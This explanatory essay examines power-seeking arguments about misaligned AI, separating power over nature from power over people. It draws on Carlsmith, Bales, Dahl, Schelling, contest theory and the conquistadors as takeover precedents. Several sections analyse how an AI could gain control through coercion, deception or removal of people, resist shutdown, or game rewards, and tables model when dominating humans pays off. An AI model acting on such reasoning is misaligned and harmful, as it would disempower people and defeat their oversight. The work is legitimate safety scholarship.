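# Power over other agents and power over nature in arguments about misaligned AI

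## What is the difference between power over nature and power over other agents?

Power over nature is the ability to change the physical world, for example by moving matter, generating energy, or building and running machines. Power over other agents is the ability to change what people or AI systems do. An agent here means anything that plans its actions towards a goal, so unlike a river, it can notice an attempt to control it and respond by resisting, bargaining, lying or going elsewhere.

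According to a well-known argument, an advanced AI system with the wrong goals would seek power and might eventually take it from humanity altogether. The word "power" here covers both power over nature and power over other agents. People can easily have one without the other, as when a brilliant engineer is very bad at running a committee. It is less clear whether an AI system could have one without the other, and whether the argument would still hold if it could.

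### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend and would not endorse. Saying that an AI system has goals does not imply that it has feelings. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) requires only that the system do something close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour by describing it that way. Planning here means using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to favoured outcomes.

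Misalignment differs from incompetence. If a company builds a system to make money on the stock market, and the system loses money because it misjudges which way a share will move, Carlsmith would call this behavior unintended but not misaligned, since the system was still trying to do what the company wanted. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

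AI systems can end up with the wrong goals because developers do not write most modern systems' behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system attempts a task repeatedly, and an automatic process adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may not match what the designers wanted. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points and never won the race. Second, the reward may be sound, but the system may learn a habit that is useful only in training. Another system, trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, learned to collect shields for protection and kept collecting them in places without monsters.

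### The argument from power-seeking

Mistakes of this sort need not threaten anyone's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People might well be harmed, but the operators could find and correct the fault. The operators would be in far more trouble if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocked them from taking back control of the grid.

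The argument for catastrophe gives a reason to expect the more troubling kind of conduct. Developers build AI systems that plan well and understand their own situation, and some of these systems turn out to have goals that nobody intended. Whatever those goals are, it helps to stay in operation, keep the goals unchanged, and gather money, energy and computing power. A system able to recognise this will tend to do these things, and so to seek power. People never wanted it to have these goals and will try to correct it or switch it off, which a capable system could foresee. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that the system's best course would be to disempower humanity before anyone could intervene. If it succeeded, there would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold so much power that humans no longer decide how civilisation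 goes.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues illustrate it with an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help even this system, which could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. These purchases differ in kind, since the assistants can refuse the job. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false of the systems people actually build. For example, training might produce a system that plans towards a bad goal but never considers plans that involve seizing power. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that its own model of the world made obvious.

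Carlsmith's report turns the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and assesses the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
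2. Companies, governments and others have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems run into situations in which they do seek power, in ways that their designers did not intend and with a high impact, for instance more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
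5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The fourth premise has two versions. The one in the list comes from the body of the report, where the systems "seek power". In the abstract, Carlsmith writes that they "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on the same argument, uses the second version. The wording affects which cases satisfy the premise. An AI system that diverted a region's electricity to its own machines, and ruined the region's industry by doing so, could meet the trillion-dollar condition without trying to make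 anyone do anything. It would have sought power, but it would be hard to say which people it had sought power over.

### Power-to and power-over

Political theorists distinguish power-to from power-over. Power-to is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not anyone else is affected. Carlsmith defines power, in a given setting, as roughly whatever would be useful to many different agents with many different aims. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as the number of options open to an agent, and remarks that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". The definition does not require a second agent, so the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reads it as a definition of power-to. A castaway alone on an island who finds a box of tools has gained power in this sense. Power over nature is power-to exercised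 on things that do not plan or respond strategically, such as matter, energy and machines.

An agent A has power over another agent B ("power-over") to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do", as the political scientist Robert Dahl put it in *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl compares two people in a street. One stands on the corner and silently commands every driver to keep to the right, and every driver does. The other is a policeman who orders traffic to turn at a junction where most of it goes straight ahead, and it turns. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only he changes what they do.

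Dahl turned the definition into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes some step, such as making a threat, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A takes no such step. The amount of A's power over B, in that one matter and by that one means, is

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M, the difference between the probabilities with and without A's action, is zero. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. If the two probabilities are equal, A has no power, however impressive A may look. M can also be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn make his son less likely to do it because he reliably goes swimming instead.

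Dahl deliberately limited the definition to relations among people, but it applies just as well when A or B is an AI system that plans and responds.

Bertrand Russell drew an earlier version of this distinction in *Power* (1938), separating power over human beings from power over dead matter and non-human forms of life. He focused on power over humans, but added that the growth of power over matter, which people owed to science, was the main cause of change in the modern world. He listed three ways of influencing a person: direct physical power over the body, as in imprisonment or killing; rewards and punishments, such as giving or withholding a job; and influence on opinion, which for Russell included propaganda and the forming of habits by drill. For arguments about AI, it makes more sense to separate things that respond strategically from things that do not than to separate humans from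 everything else, because a capable AI system then falls in the same group as a person.

### A dam and the town below it

Suppose an agent, human or artificial, gains control of a dam and so has electricity. To get more, it needs to know about water levels, turbines and transmission lines, and if its calculations are right, it will succeed. This is power over nature, and it is useful for many purposes.

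Now suppose the agent wants the residents of the town downstream to move out of the valley, pay a toll, or obey its instructions. Running the turbines well achieves none of this. Control of the dam is what Dahl calls a base of power, a resource that an actor can exploit to affect someone else's behaviour. Dahl describes a base as inert until the actor exploits it, so the agent has to do something further. All three of Russell's methods are open to it. It can threaten to flood the valley, offer cheap electricity to households that comply, or try to persuade the town that moving is in everyone's interest. The residents, meanwhile, can go to court, call for troops, stall, or pretend to agree.

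Dahl's measure shows the difference between the two kinds of power. Suppose the town has a 1 in 100 chance of paying the toll unprompted, and a 60 in 100 chance if the agent threatens to cut off the town's electricity. The agent's power over the town in this matter is 0.59. If the town then buys its own generators and the threat no longer makes any difference, the agent's power over the town falls to zero, though the dam produces as much electricity as before. Conversely, if the turbines break down and the agent keeps this quiet, it has lost its electricity but may still collect the toll.

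The dam may still help a great deal in gaining power over people. In *Power*, Russell imagined a technically trained oligarchy that controlled aircraft, navies and power stations, and did not need to win over its subjects. It could encourage a region to depend on its electricity, then punish disobedience by cutting off heat and light. Such machinery gives its owners power over the people who depend on it, and the town with its own generators did not.

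Russell and Dahl would classify the case differently if the agent opened the gates and drowned the valley without warning. Killing is on Russell's list, so he would count this as power over human beings. It fits Dahl's definition badly, because the agent has not made the victims do anything they would not otherwise have done. Threatening a flood is clearly an exercise of power-over, but an unannounced flood is better described as power over water, with terrible consequences for people. The distinction matters because an AI catastrophe could in principle happen either way.

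### What the argument leaves open

One question for the argument about misaligned AI is how different the two kinds of power are in practice, and in particular whether skill at one brings skill at the other. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power in today's world includes scientific research and engineering as well as political strategy, hacking, and the persuasion or manipulation of people. An AI system might be far better than any human at some of these and mediocre at the rest.

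Another question is which kind of power the argument needs. The case for instrumental convergence rests on the usefulness of power in general, but its conclusion is about the disempowerment of humans, so it needs a further step. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes power-seeking as a preference for keeping options open and explicitly not as a wish to dominate humans. It adds that a sufficiently capable system might decide to control whatever could interfere with its objectives, including the people able to switch it off. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more directly that disempowering humanity would be very useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so a system with such a goal would have a strong incentive to do it. Both may be right, but this is a claim about humans as obstacles, and the usefulness of energy or computers does not establish it. A takeover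 might also come about through power over nature alone, in which case the argument could succeed without a claim about power over people.

If power is relative, as Thomas Hobbes supposed in the seventeenth century, what counts is having more of it than somebody else. Carlsmith reports an experiment in which the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AI systems to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight. They learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The ramp had no obvious use to the hiders, who took it because it was useful to their opponents. Two farmers who each improve their own land have no such reason to interfere with one another. Relations between humans and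 advanced AI systems might resemble either case, but the incentive to disempower people is much stronger if they resemble the hide-and-seek game.

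## Why is it harder to control agents than to control things?

People and capable AI systems can work out what somebody intends to do to them and act on it beforehand. A river can wreck a dam, but it can't anticipate the builder's plans. An engineer can use past floods to estimate how high the water will rise, and making the estimate won't make the next flood any higher.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. To kick the rock, the kicker needs to know its mass, how firmly it sits, the slope beyond it, and what the impact will do to the kicker's foot. None of these depends on the kicker's plans. But a person may dodge, strike first, or hit back afterwards, so the kicker has to guess what the person expects, which depends partly on what the person thinks the kicker will do.

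John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, made the same contrast in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with Robinson Crusoe and a trader in a market. Crusoe, alone on his island, controls everything that affects his result except things like the weather, which he can handle by working out the odds. The trader's result also depends on the choices of other people, who are reasoning about the trader too, so the trader can't treat their choices as a matter of odds. Increasing the number of goods Crusoe manages from ten to ten thousand makes his calculation longer, but adding a single neighbour gives him a different sort of problem.

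The encyclopedia illustrates the change with a fugitive who has to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who use the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. With no one in pursuit, the fugitive takes the safe bridge. The choice is harder if a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, able to wait at only one bridge but certain to shoot anyone who crosses there. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will wait at it. But the fugitive can foresee this, and the pursuer can foresee that the fugitive will, so no bridge is best once both have thought it through.

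The fugitive and the pursuer should each choose a bridge at random, with the right odds. If the pursuer cares only whether the fugitive dies, the fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30 per cent of the time, the rocky bridge 33 per cent and the cobra bridge 37 per cent, and will survive about 60 per cent of the time. The pursuer's presence makes the safest bridge the one the fugitive should use least, even though the bridges themselves haven't changed.

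### What agents do that obstacles cannot

Suppose a company wants to build a road through a hill. Its engineers drill samples, calculate how much explosive they need, blast, and clear the rubble. They assume that the rock will be as hard on the day as it was in the samples, that nobody has tampered with the samples to mislead them, and that the rock won't retaliate. If villagers live on the hill and want to stay, the company can't assume that their resistance will stay the same, that they will be honest about their plans, or that they won't retaliate.

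If villagers resist a company's digging, the difficulty of the job depends on the company's plan. They may lie down in front of the diggers, and if the company sends guards, they may bring relatives from the next valley. The company's estimate of the force it needs can then be wrong because the company acted on it. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War*, thought that writers on strategy kept making mistakes because they copied the mechanical arts, which work on inanimate matter, whereas war is a struggle "against a living and reacting force".

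Agents can also retaliate, harming the company elsewhere or later. Villagers can sue, damage machines at another site, or persuade a neighbouring town to cancel its contract with the company. Unlike rubble, which stays where the company puts it, a family that the company evicted last year can still harm it this year.

Agents can deceive whoever is trying to control them, which makes the information behind a plan less reliable. A fugitive can learn the habits of cobras by watching them, because cobras don't hide their habits. Villagers who know that a company is counting them can hide their numbers, or sign an agreement they don't intend to keep. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a passage in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener asked whether the scientist's enemy is a Manichaean devil, a force opposed to order, or an Augustinian one, the absence of order. In these terms, a villager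 with a forged survey is a Manichaean problem, while unexpectedly hard rock is an Augustinian one.

Bargaining can help the company as well as hinder it. Unlike rock, villagers can agree to sell and move, and they may know a better route. But each household can also hold out for more money, and the last one to sell is in a very strong position because the company has already bought everything else and can't finish without that household's land.

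### A contest in numbers

The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, quantifies the difference between an obstacle and a rival. It belongs to a branch of economics that studies people who fight over property, for example by buying weapons, hiring lawyers or bribing judges, instead of trading it (Corchón, *The theory of contests*).

Two sides spend efforts x and y on a prize worth 100. The side that spends x gets the share x/(x + y) of the prize. (On another reading, it wins the whole prize with that probability.) Neither side gets its effort back, so the first side's net gain is

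100 · x/(x + y) − x

Suppose the other side is an obstacle fixed at y = 1. An extra unit of effort then brings in 100/(x + 1)², which shrinks as x grows. More effort is worthwhile until the next unit brings in only 1, which equals the effort spent. This happens when x + 1 = 10, so the best effort is 9, which wins 90 of the 100 for a net gain of 81.

Suppose the obstacle is instead a rival that wants the prize just as much and can respond. If the first side keeps its effort at 9, the rival's best reply is 21, and the first side gets a share of 30 and a net gain of 21. The first side would then do better to raise its effort to nearly 25, and the rival would adjust again. They settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its effort alone. Here each side puts in 25, gets half the prize, and nets 25. Together they use 50 in effort to divide a prize of 100, which they would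 also have split equally if neither had made any effort.

| Opponent | Own effort | Opponent's effort | Own share | Own net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle | 9 | 1 | 90 | 81 |
| Equal rival that replies to an effort of 9 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 21 |
| Equal rival, both sides adjusting | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Rival that pays nine times as much for each unit of effort, both sides adjusting | 9 | 1 | 90 | 81 |

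In the last row of the table, the rival gives up nine times as much as the agent for each unit of effort, and the equilibrium is 9 against 1, the same as with the obstacle. This rival still reasons and responds, but doing much isn't worthwhile for it. So a big enough advantage lets an agent treat other agents almost as if they were things.

The model leaves a great deal out, and several of the omissions make fighting look less wasteful than it is. One is how much a lead in effort matters. A more general version raises x and y in the share to a power τ, so that a larger τ gives more of the prize to whoever is ahead. A formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that each of two equal rivals nets 50 − 25τ, which is the familiar 25 when τ is 1 and nothing when τ is 2. Extra rivals also reduce what each contestant nets. With four equal contestants and τ at 1, each nets only 6.25.

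The simple contest also happens all at once, whereas in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) the winner emerges from a series of battles. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), two players who take turns reach the same outcome as two who move at the same time. With more than two, the first mover has an advantage, and when a handful of players move in turn, their combined effort can be worth almost as much as the prize.

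Real people also spend more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 laboratory studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them, with a median of 72 per cent above equilibrium. In the example above, that would mean efforts of 43 each and a net gain of 7. Some of this overspending is probably error. Some seems to come from a wish to win for its own sake, because when Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent of the participants still paid to compete. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report that overspending in the pooled data also grows with the number of contestants. These were people playing for small sums, and AI systems might well behave differently.

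Finally, nobody in the model can lie, take revenge afterwards, damage the prize or make a deal. Ruling out deals matters most, because both sides would prefer to get 50 each with no effort if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

### Persuasion

An agent can deal with other agents in its way by persuasion (changing what they believe), coercion (changing what they stand to gain or lose) or removal. These roughly match Russell's three ways of influencing a person.

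A big advantage of persuasion is that people who have changed their minds don't need guarding. If the hill really is about to collapse, the company can be honest and show the villagers the measurements, and they will probably leave. But honest persuasion works only when the facts favour the persuader and the audience can check them or trusts someone who has. A lie can work in more situations, but the liar has to keep the story consistent while the villagers compare notes and ask their own surveyor.

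When a speaker's false claim is exposed, people are also less likely to believe that speaker's later true claims. Thomas Schelling gives an example in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Rome declined to defend Saguntum, an allied town in Spain, and the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed it. When Roman envoys then asked the Volciani, a Spanish people, for an alliance, the eldest of the Volciani told them to look for friends somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum.

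Persuasion can also change what people believe without changing what they do. A villager may come to agree that the road would be good for the region and still refuse to move, because they want to keep their house. And however persuasive a speaker is, others can usually speak too, so a struggle over opinion may resemble the contest above, with both sides spending heavily and each winning half the audience.

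### Coercion

Coercion works through what people want and fear, without changing their other beliefs. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but the power to hurt works only on someone who has something to lose and can choose to avoid losing it. Drivers at a junction get their way partly by threatening a collision that would damage both cars, and Schelling points out that this threat doesn't work on an empty vehicle.

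A coercer needs a credible threat, which is hard to make because carrying it out often hurts the coercer too. Schelling gives the example of a pirate in a film who holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The pirate's mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them where it is, and both the captive and the pirate know that.

The coercer also needs to give a believable assurance that people who obey will not be harmed. "One more step and I shoot" stops people only if they think standing still will keep them safe. If they expect to be shot anyway, they have no reason to obey and may have a reason to shoot first. Blackmailers often face this problem, since someone who pays once can't be sure that the demands will end. Making the threat more frightening does not help, and may make the problem worse, because it can suggest that the coercer means harm whatever happens.

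The coercer also has to monitor the people it threatens. Schelling says the pain must appear to depend on what the victim does, so the coercer has to know what the victim did. It is easy to see whether a garrison has left a town, but much harder to see whether an engineer is working as fast as possible or a farmer has hidden a tenth of the grain.

Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps people from starting something, from "compellence", which makes them do something. Deterrence is usually easier. The coercer can lay a minefield and wait, and the demand "stay where you are" needs little explanation. The demand "go back" has to specify how far, and it needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance. An agent that wanted labour or obedience from people would mostly have to use compellence.

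People under threat can also weaken the threat by defying it in small steps. Schelling calls this "salami tactics" and gives the example of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about, and no single step is bad enough to punish. If the coercer lets every small breach pass, the threat stops working, but punishing each one takes a lot of resources.

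Coercion also leaves the next move to the other side. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, this is one reason soldiers dislike the theory, since the military believes in holding the initiative at all times.

Threats can work very well under the right conditions. In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied policy, and had threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The threat worked because it was easy to carry out, de Gaulle knew what he had to do to get supplies again, and anyone could see whether the troops had gone.

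### Removal

The agent can also kill people, lock them up, drive them out, or disable them. These methods need no threats or trust, and they end resistance if they are complete. But, as Schelling wrote, "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A police officer who knocks a man out has to carry him to jail, so officers learn holds that hurt only if the man stops walking.

The main drawback of removing people is losing everything they would have done. According to Schelling, Genghis Khan at first exterminated the peoples he defeated because he thought they could never be friends, but he later found live captives more useful, for instance as hostages to march in front of his army. The size of the loss depends on the agent doing the removing. A company that drives off villagers loses a lot if it needs them to work on its road, but very little if it has machines for all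 of the work.

Removing some people also alerts the rest. Those who see one village disappear have a reason to arm, find allies or attack first, since theirs may be next. In the encyclopedia's example of the man on the hill, the kicker will probably fail unless he can disguise his plans until it is too late to dodge. An agent that means to remove people therefore has to hide its plans, act quickly, or be strong enough that the warning doesn't matter. A partial success may be the worst result for the agent, because the survivors know what it wants and no longer believe its assurances.

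### Cases near the line

Some things that nobody would call agents also adapt. If a few bacteria in an infection carry a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic, the drug kills the rest, the protected ones multiply, and the next dose does less. Insects become resistant to pesticides in the same way. A doctor who ignored this would be making a mistake, since the treatment itself can make the infection harder to treat.

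But bacteria do not anticipate a drug, and they do not respond to it with threats, offers or lies. Biologists can therefore forecast resistance much as engineers forecast floods, and plan around it. For example, farmers who grow crops that kill insects often plant some ordinary crop nearby, so that insects without resistance survive and breed with those that have it.

Animals are somewhere between agents and things. The encyclopedia groups cobras with falling rocks as part of a passive world, which is reasonable for someone crossing a bridge. Rats are harder to control, because a rat that falls ill after eating poisoned bait will avoid that bait in future. A burglar can quiet a guard dog with a piece of meat, but can't promise it more next week in return for silence.

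Large numbers of people can be easier to predict than a few. Von Neumann and Morgenstern point out that physicists have an almost exact theory of a gas with about 10²⁵ particles, but find the solar system much harder, though it has only a handful of major bodies. They hoped very large markets would turn out to be similarly simple. The encyclopedia gives the example of a single seller facing many customers, none of whom buys enough to influence the seller. The seller can look for the most profitable price much as an engineer looks for the best angle for a blade.

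An agent might be able to manage a whole society by statistics, without outwitting anyone in particular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that this is difficult because people, unlike particles, can form coalitions. If a seller's customers join together, the seller again faces a few large players. Similarly, an agent that pushed a population hard enough would give people a reason to organise. So the statistical approach should work best for an agent that people don't notice or don't mind.

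### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the best-known cases of small forces taking control of large populations, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* brought them into the debate about AI. Some people had argued that a single AI system could not take over unless it had more power than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that a few hundred men had done something similar with better technology and strategic and diplomatic cunning.

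Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. Steel and horses helped them win battles, but they could not have taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by themselves. The city of Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, fought Cortés first and then joined him, and other peoples followed. By the final siege in 1521, his army was overwhelmingly indigenous. The capital stood on a lake, and the Spaniards attacked it with small warships. The timbers were cut in Tlaxcala, and thousands of porters carried the ships over the mountains in pieces. The Spaniards knew how to build the ships, and their allies supplied most of the labour.

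Cortés's allies had plans of their own. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, they had found a useful new weapon against an old enemy. Spanish technology mattered partly because it made the Spaniards worth joining. In this case, power over nature helped Cortés gain power over people by giving him something to bargain with.

Cortés also tried coercion, taking the emperor Moctezuma hostage and trying to rule through him. Taking a hostage works only as long as people will give in to keep the hostage alive. It worked for some months, but in 1520 the people of the city rebelled and stopped obeying Moctezuma. He died, and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses.

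In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and the Spaniards killed him anyway. Pizarro also found local allies and arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. But in 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had set up as a cooperative ruler, rebelled and besieged them in Cusco.

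The evidence from the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs needs careful handling. Kokotajlo says in the post that he is not a historian and invites corrections. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, a student journal article, warns that the Spanish sources present the conquest as a just war and make the native population seem childlike. This is a reason to distrust stories in which prophecy paralysed Moctezuma or Spanish cleverness alone won the war. Cortés disabled his ships without burning them, and the war took two years, but in the encyclopedia's version, which illustrates commitment well, he burned them and the Aztecs withdrew to the hills when they saw how confident he was.

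Disease is the largest complication. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, between the Spanish flight and the siege, and killed Moctezuma's successor. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca ruler whose death set off the civil war in Peru. Nobody planned these epidemics, so the conquests are a poor measure of what cunning and steel weapons could achieve alone. Kokotajlo's third case helps because disease gave the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque no such advantage when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, though he did not conquer empires.

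Kokotajlo later read more history and reported in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall view had not changed. In *predictions questions about conquistadors* he ranked the technologies that mattered to Cortés as steel armour, horses, steel weapons and then guns, but gave himself only a 20 per cent chance of having the order right. The three cases were also chosen because they succeeded. An estimate of how often a small, well-equipped group can do this would have to include the expeditions that failed, and the post was not meant to provide one.

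## Does an AI that seeks power for its goals thereby seek power over people?

People resist, lie and retaliate, so an AI system that wanted power for the sake of some other goal might prefer to get it from dams and mines. Arguments about misaligned AI nevertheless often move quickly from the power that AI systems gain to the power that humans lose. In its simplest form, the reasoning goes like this:

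1. Whenever one agent gains power, another agent loses it.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gain power, and very capable systems will succeed.
3. So people will lose power to AI systems.

Bales argues that this reasoning uses "power" in two senses. The first premise is plausible for power-over, because A can't control B unless B is under A's control. The second premise is about power-to. Instrumental convergence supports it because money, energy and computers help with almost any goal, whether or not anyone else is affected. Someone who discovers a cure for cancer may gain power-to by becoming rich, and the patients who recover gain power-to as well. If AI systems gained power only in this way, nobody would need to lose any.

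Bales avoids calling power-over zero-sum, because that would mean measuring the gain and the loss on a single scale. A jailer's gain from holding a prisoner is hard to compare with what the prisoner loses, but the jailer can't gain without the prisoner losing. Even if every gain in power meant a loss for someone else, the losers might be animals and not people.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

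Being under someone's power isn't always a loss. A basketball coach decides when the team trains and who plays where, but a good coach does this with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales takes this example from the philosopher Amy Allen and holds that power over people disempowers them when it is illegitimate. He calls this domination. An AI system would dominate people if, for example, it made them work in its mines by threatening to cut off their water.

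Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, making friends and doing something worthwhile. An AI system that covered most of the world's farmland with solar panels would incapacitate the people who went hungry, even if it never gave anyone an order.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and can live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which people have no say. Bales accepts that some readers won't call this disempowerment, and thinks that whether it counts depends partly on how bad it would be.

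In an AI takeover, humans no longer decide how civilisation goes. This is a form of disenfranchisement, so it doesn't strictly require AI systems to control anybody. Domination does require control, but it needn't make anyone poor, since servants can live comfortably and still have to obey their master.

On one view of domination, which Bales connects with the philosopher Philip Pettit, even a kind master who never gives orders dominates a slave, because the master could give one at any time. On this view, very capable AI systems that ran the economy and the armed forces would probably dominate people even without using their power. Bales thinks this is fairly clear and concentrates on the harder question of whether AI systems would actually use such power.

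### Why an AI system might want control

Bales offers two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that AI systems would gain power over people and use it, and the other is to show that gaining power-to can itself disempower people, even if nobody controls them. For the first, Bales gives two reasons why a system might want power over people as a means to power-to. People can do useful work, such as running power stations and repairing machines, so a system that controlled them could get more done. People are also a threat, because they might shut the system down or build a competitor to it.

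How much control an AI would want depends on the scope of its goals. Bales compares two systems that deal in stocks. One aims to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The other aims to make money, with no limit on how much, how or when. The adviser has little use for anyone's labour and little reason to worry about what people do next year. The money-maker always has a use for more labour, and may treat even minor interference as worth preventing.

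Even a system that treated people as a threat might not need to control much of their lives. Governments already keep some dangerous technologies away from individuals while leaving people free to do most other things, and an AI system could do the same. But narrow goals don't guarantee safety. Bales notes that if taking over were easy enough, a group of AI systems with narrow goals might agree to take over together and use what they gained to satisfy every member's goals.

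Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have broad goals. If they do, they might also ruin people without controlling them, by taking the resources people live on.

### The Goldilocks zone

An AI system might seek control over people to use their labour or to remove the threat they pose, but both reasons weaken as the system becomes more capable. A very strong system can do the work better itself and has little to fear from human resistance, so it may have no reason to control people. Bales concludes that the argument works best for systems in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, which are strong enough to control people but weak enough to gain from it.

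Suppose an AI system can control people, trade with them or leave them alone. If it controls them, it gets their labour but must spend resources on controlling them. If it trades, it gets the same labour but pays wages and still runs the risk that free people will interfere with it. If it leaves them alone, it faces only that risk.

| AI system | Value of human labour | Wages | Expected loss from free people | Cost of control | Net result of control | Net result of trade | Net result of leaving people alone |
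|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 25 | 10 | 60 | −20 | 5 | −10 |
| Middling | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| Strong | 1 | 15 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −15 | −1 |
| Strong, with very cheap control | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −15 | −1 |

The weak system does best by trading, the middling one by controlling people, and the strong one by leaving them alone. In the last row, people are again worth almost nothing and threaten almost nothing, but the resources needed to control them are smaller still, so the system still has reason to do it. The range of strengths at which control is the best option therefore has an upper end only if the benefits of control shrink faster than the resources it takes. Nothing guarantees this, because the abilities that protect an AI system from people also make people easier for it to control.

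People may also remain a threat to an AI system after they become too weak to win a fight against it, because they might still be able to build another one just as capable. A strong system would then have a lasting reason to stop them, though it might only need to control a few laboratories and chip factories.

Bales says that if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, AI systems should at some point pass through a stage where they can control large numbers of people and still need them. But he also allows that any system able to control that many people might already be too capable to need them. This is somewhat plausible, since coercion takes a lot of monitoring and guarding, and a system with enough machines to guard a mine could probably use them to dig. Abilities can be uneven, though. A system that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but couldn't repair a power line would have ways to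 control people and a strong need for their labor.

It is hard to say how long a system would stay in the zone. The time could be short if AI systems help design better ones, or much longer if they have to wait for factories to build the robots that would replace human workers. A system that expected to be much stronger soon might wait rather than try to control people, unless it thought they would correct its goals first.

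Bales suggests that people might lose power only temporarily, and that a system that had outgrown them might leave them alone, especially if its goals were narrow. But people might not regain their power, because the system could by then have disarmed them and dismantled their governments. If controlling them had become as easy as in the last row of the table, the system would also have little reason to stop.

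### Trade or force

Control by force also has to work better than trade. Countries sometimes go to war for the products of another country's labour, but they more often buy them, partly because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. Bales thinks an AI system could face the same choice. If it attacked people, they would probably fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among other AI systems. In the table, if this raised the middling system's cost of control from 15 to 30, the net value of control would be −10 and that of trade −5, so trade would be the better choice.

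Trade can also make an attack less likely by giving each side something to lose. But Bales cites a study by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, who found that while trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, trade with many partners can raise it, because each partner becomes easier to replace. An AI system that can trade with other AI systems might similarly find people easy to replace.

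An AI system that is weak enough to need people may also be too weak to attack them safely. But an agent can need people and still be strong enough to use force against them. Plantation owners in the Americas, for example, badly needed workers and got them by enslaving people.

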